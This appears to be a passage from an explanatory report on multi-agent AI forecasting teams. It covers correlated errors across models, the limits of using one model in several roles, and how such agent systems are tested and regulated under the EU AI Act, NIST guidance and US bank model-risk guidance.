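We know of no trial that isolates the effect of such a role, but indirect evidence supports it. In Shen and colleagues' business tasks, agents that saw the whole problem considered ethics more reliably than agents with narrow jobs. But reviewers sometimes approved bad plans, so adding a reviewer isn't enough. The reviewer needs the original evidence and the authority to reject the result.

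Giving one agent this much influence also creates a risk, because everyone else may defer to it even if it overlooks the strait. The agent should therefore work from the specialists' sealed answers and report its scenarios separately, so a person can see how each one changes the result.

### Different models

Using different models reduces only the errors that they don't share. If the models' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

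n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42. At that correlation, five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 2.4.

Choosing the most accurate models can make the bias worse. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aitchison and colleagues, which found that forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more diverse models can add useful information. In Peng and colleagues' own tests, a plain average of two models did at least as well as the better model alone in 66% of pairs. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Some combination matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

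Mixing models still does more to reduce bias than giving one model several roles. In the Delphi experiment, different models kept most of their disagreement after feedback, while one model playing different roles lost nearly all of it. Five roles on one model are therefore a poor check on that model's errors. Before paying for a second model, a developer can measure how often the two make the same mistake on past cases, especially those where a danger was real.

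### Who has to test the whole system?

In a 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues advise organizations that control all their own agents to test them together in stages, starting with simulations and moving toward real use, so that early failures do little harm. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and observations of the system at work.

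This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. If the manufacturer's agent consults agents run by a carrier and an insurer, the manufacturer can't test them separately or see what they have read. Its contracts could require the sources behind each forecast, records of the messages exchanged, and notice before a partner changes its model. Without these terms, two partners could pass on the same bulletin as if it were separate evidence.

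The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring companies to test the assembled system. Its rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, require providers to test a system against measures and thresholds that suit its purpose. The system must also be resilient to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. If a company sold a team of agents as one high-risk product, testing only the individual agents would probably not be enough. But as far as we know, the rules don't require the provider to compare the agents' separate results with their joint results. The rules also cover only certain uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not choosing a shipping supplier.

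The US standards agency NIST asks developers, in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, to measure performance under conditions similar to real use. For a team of agents, that means testing them together. US bank regulators went further in 2011, with guidance telling banks to consider the combined risk from all their models, including models that depend on one another or share data and assumptions. We know of no equivalent duty for a manufacturer that uses AI agents to choose suppliers, so the manufacturer would have to decide for itself to test the whole team and name a person responsible for the final forecast.
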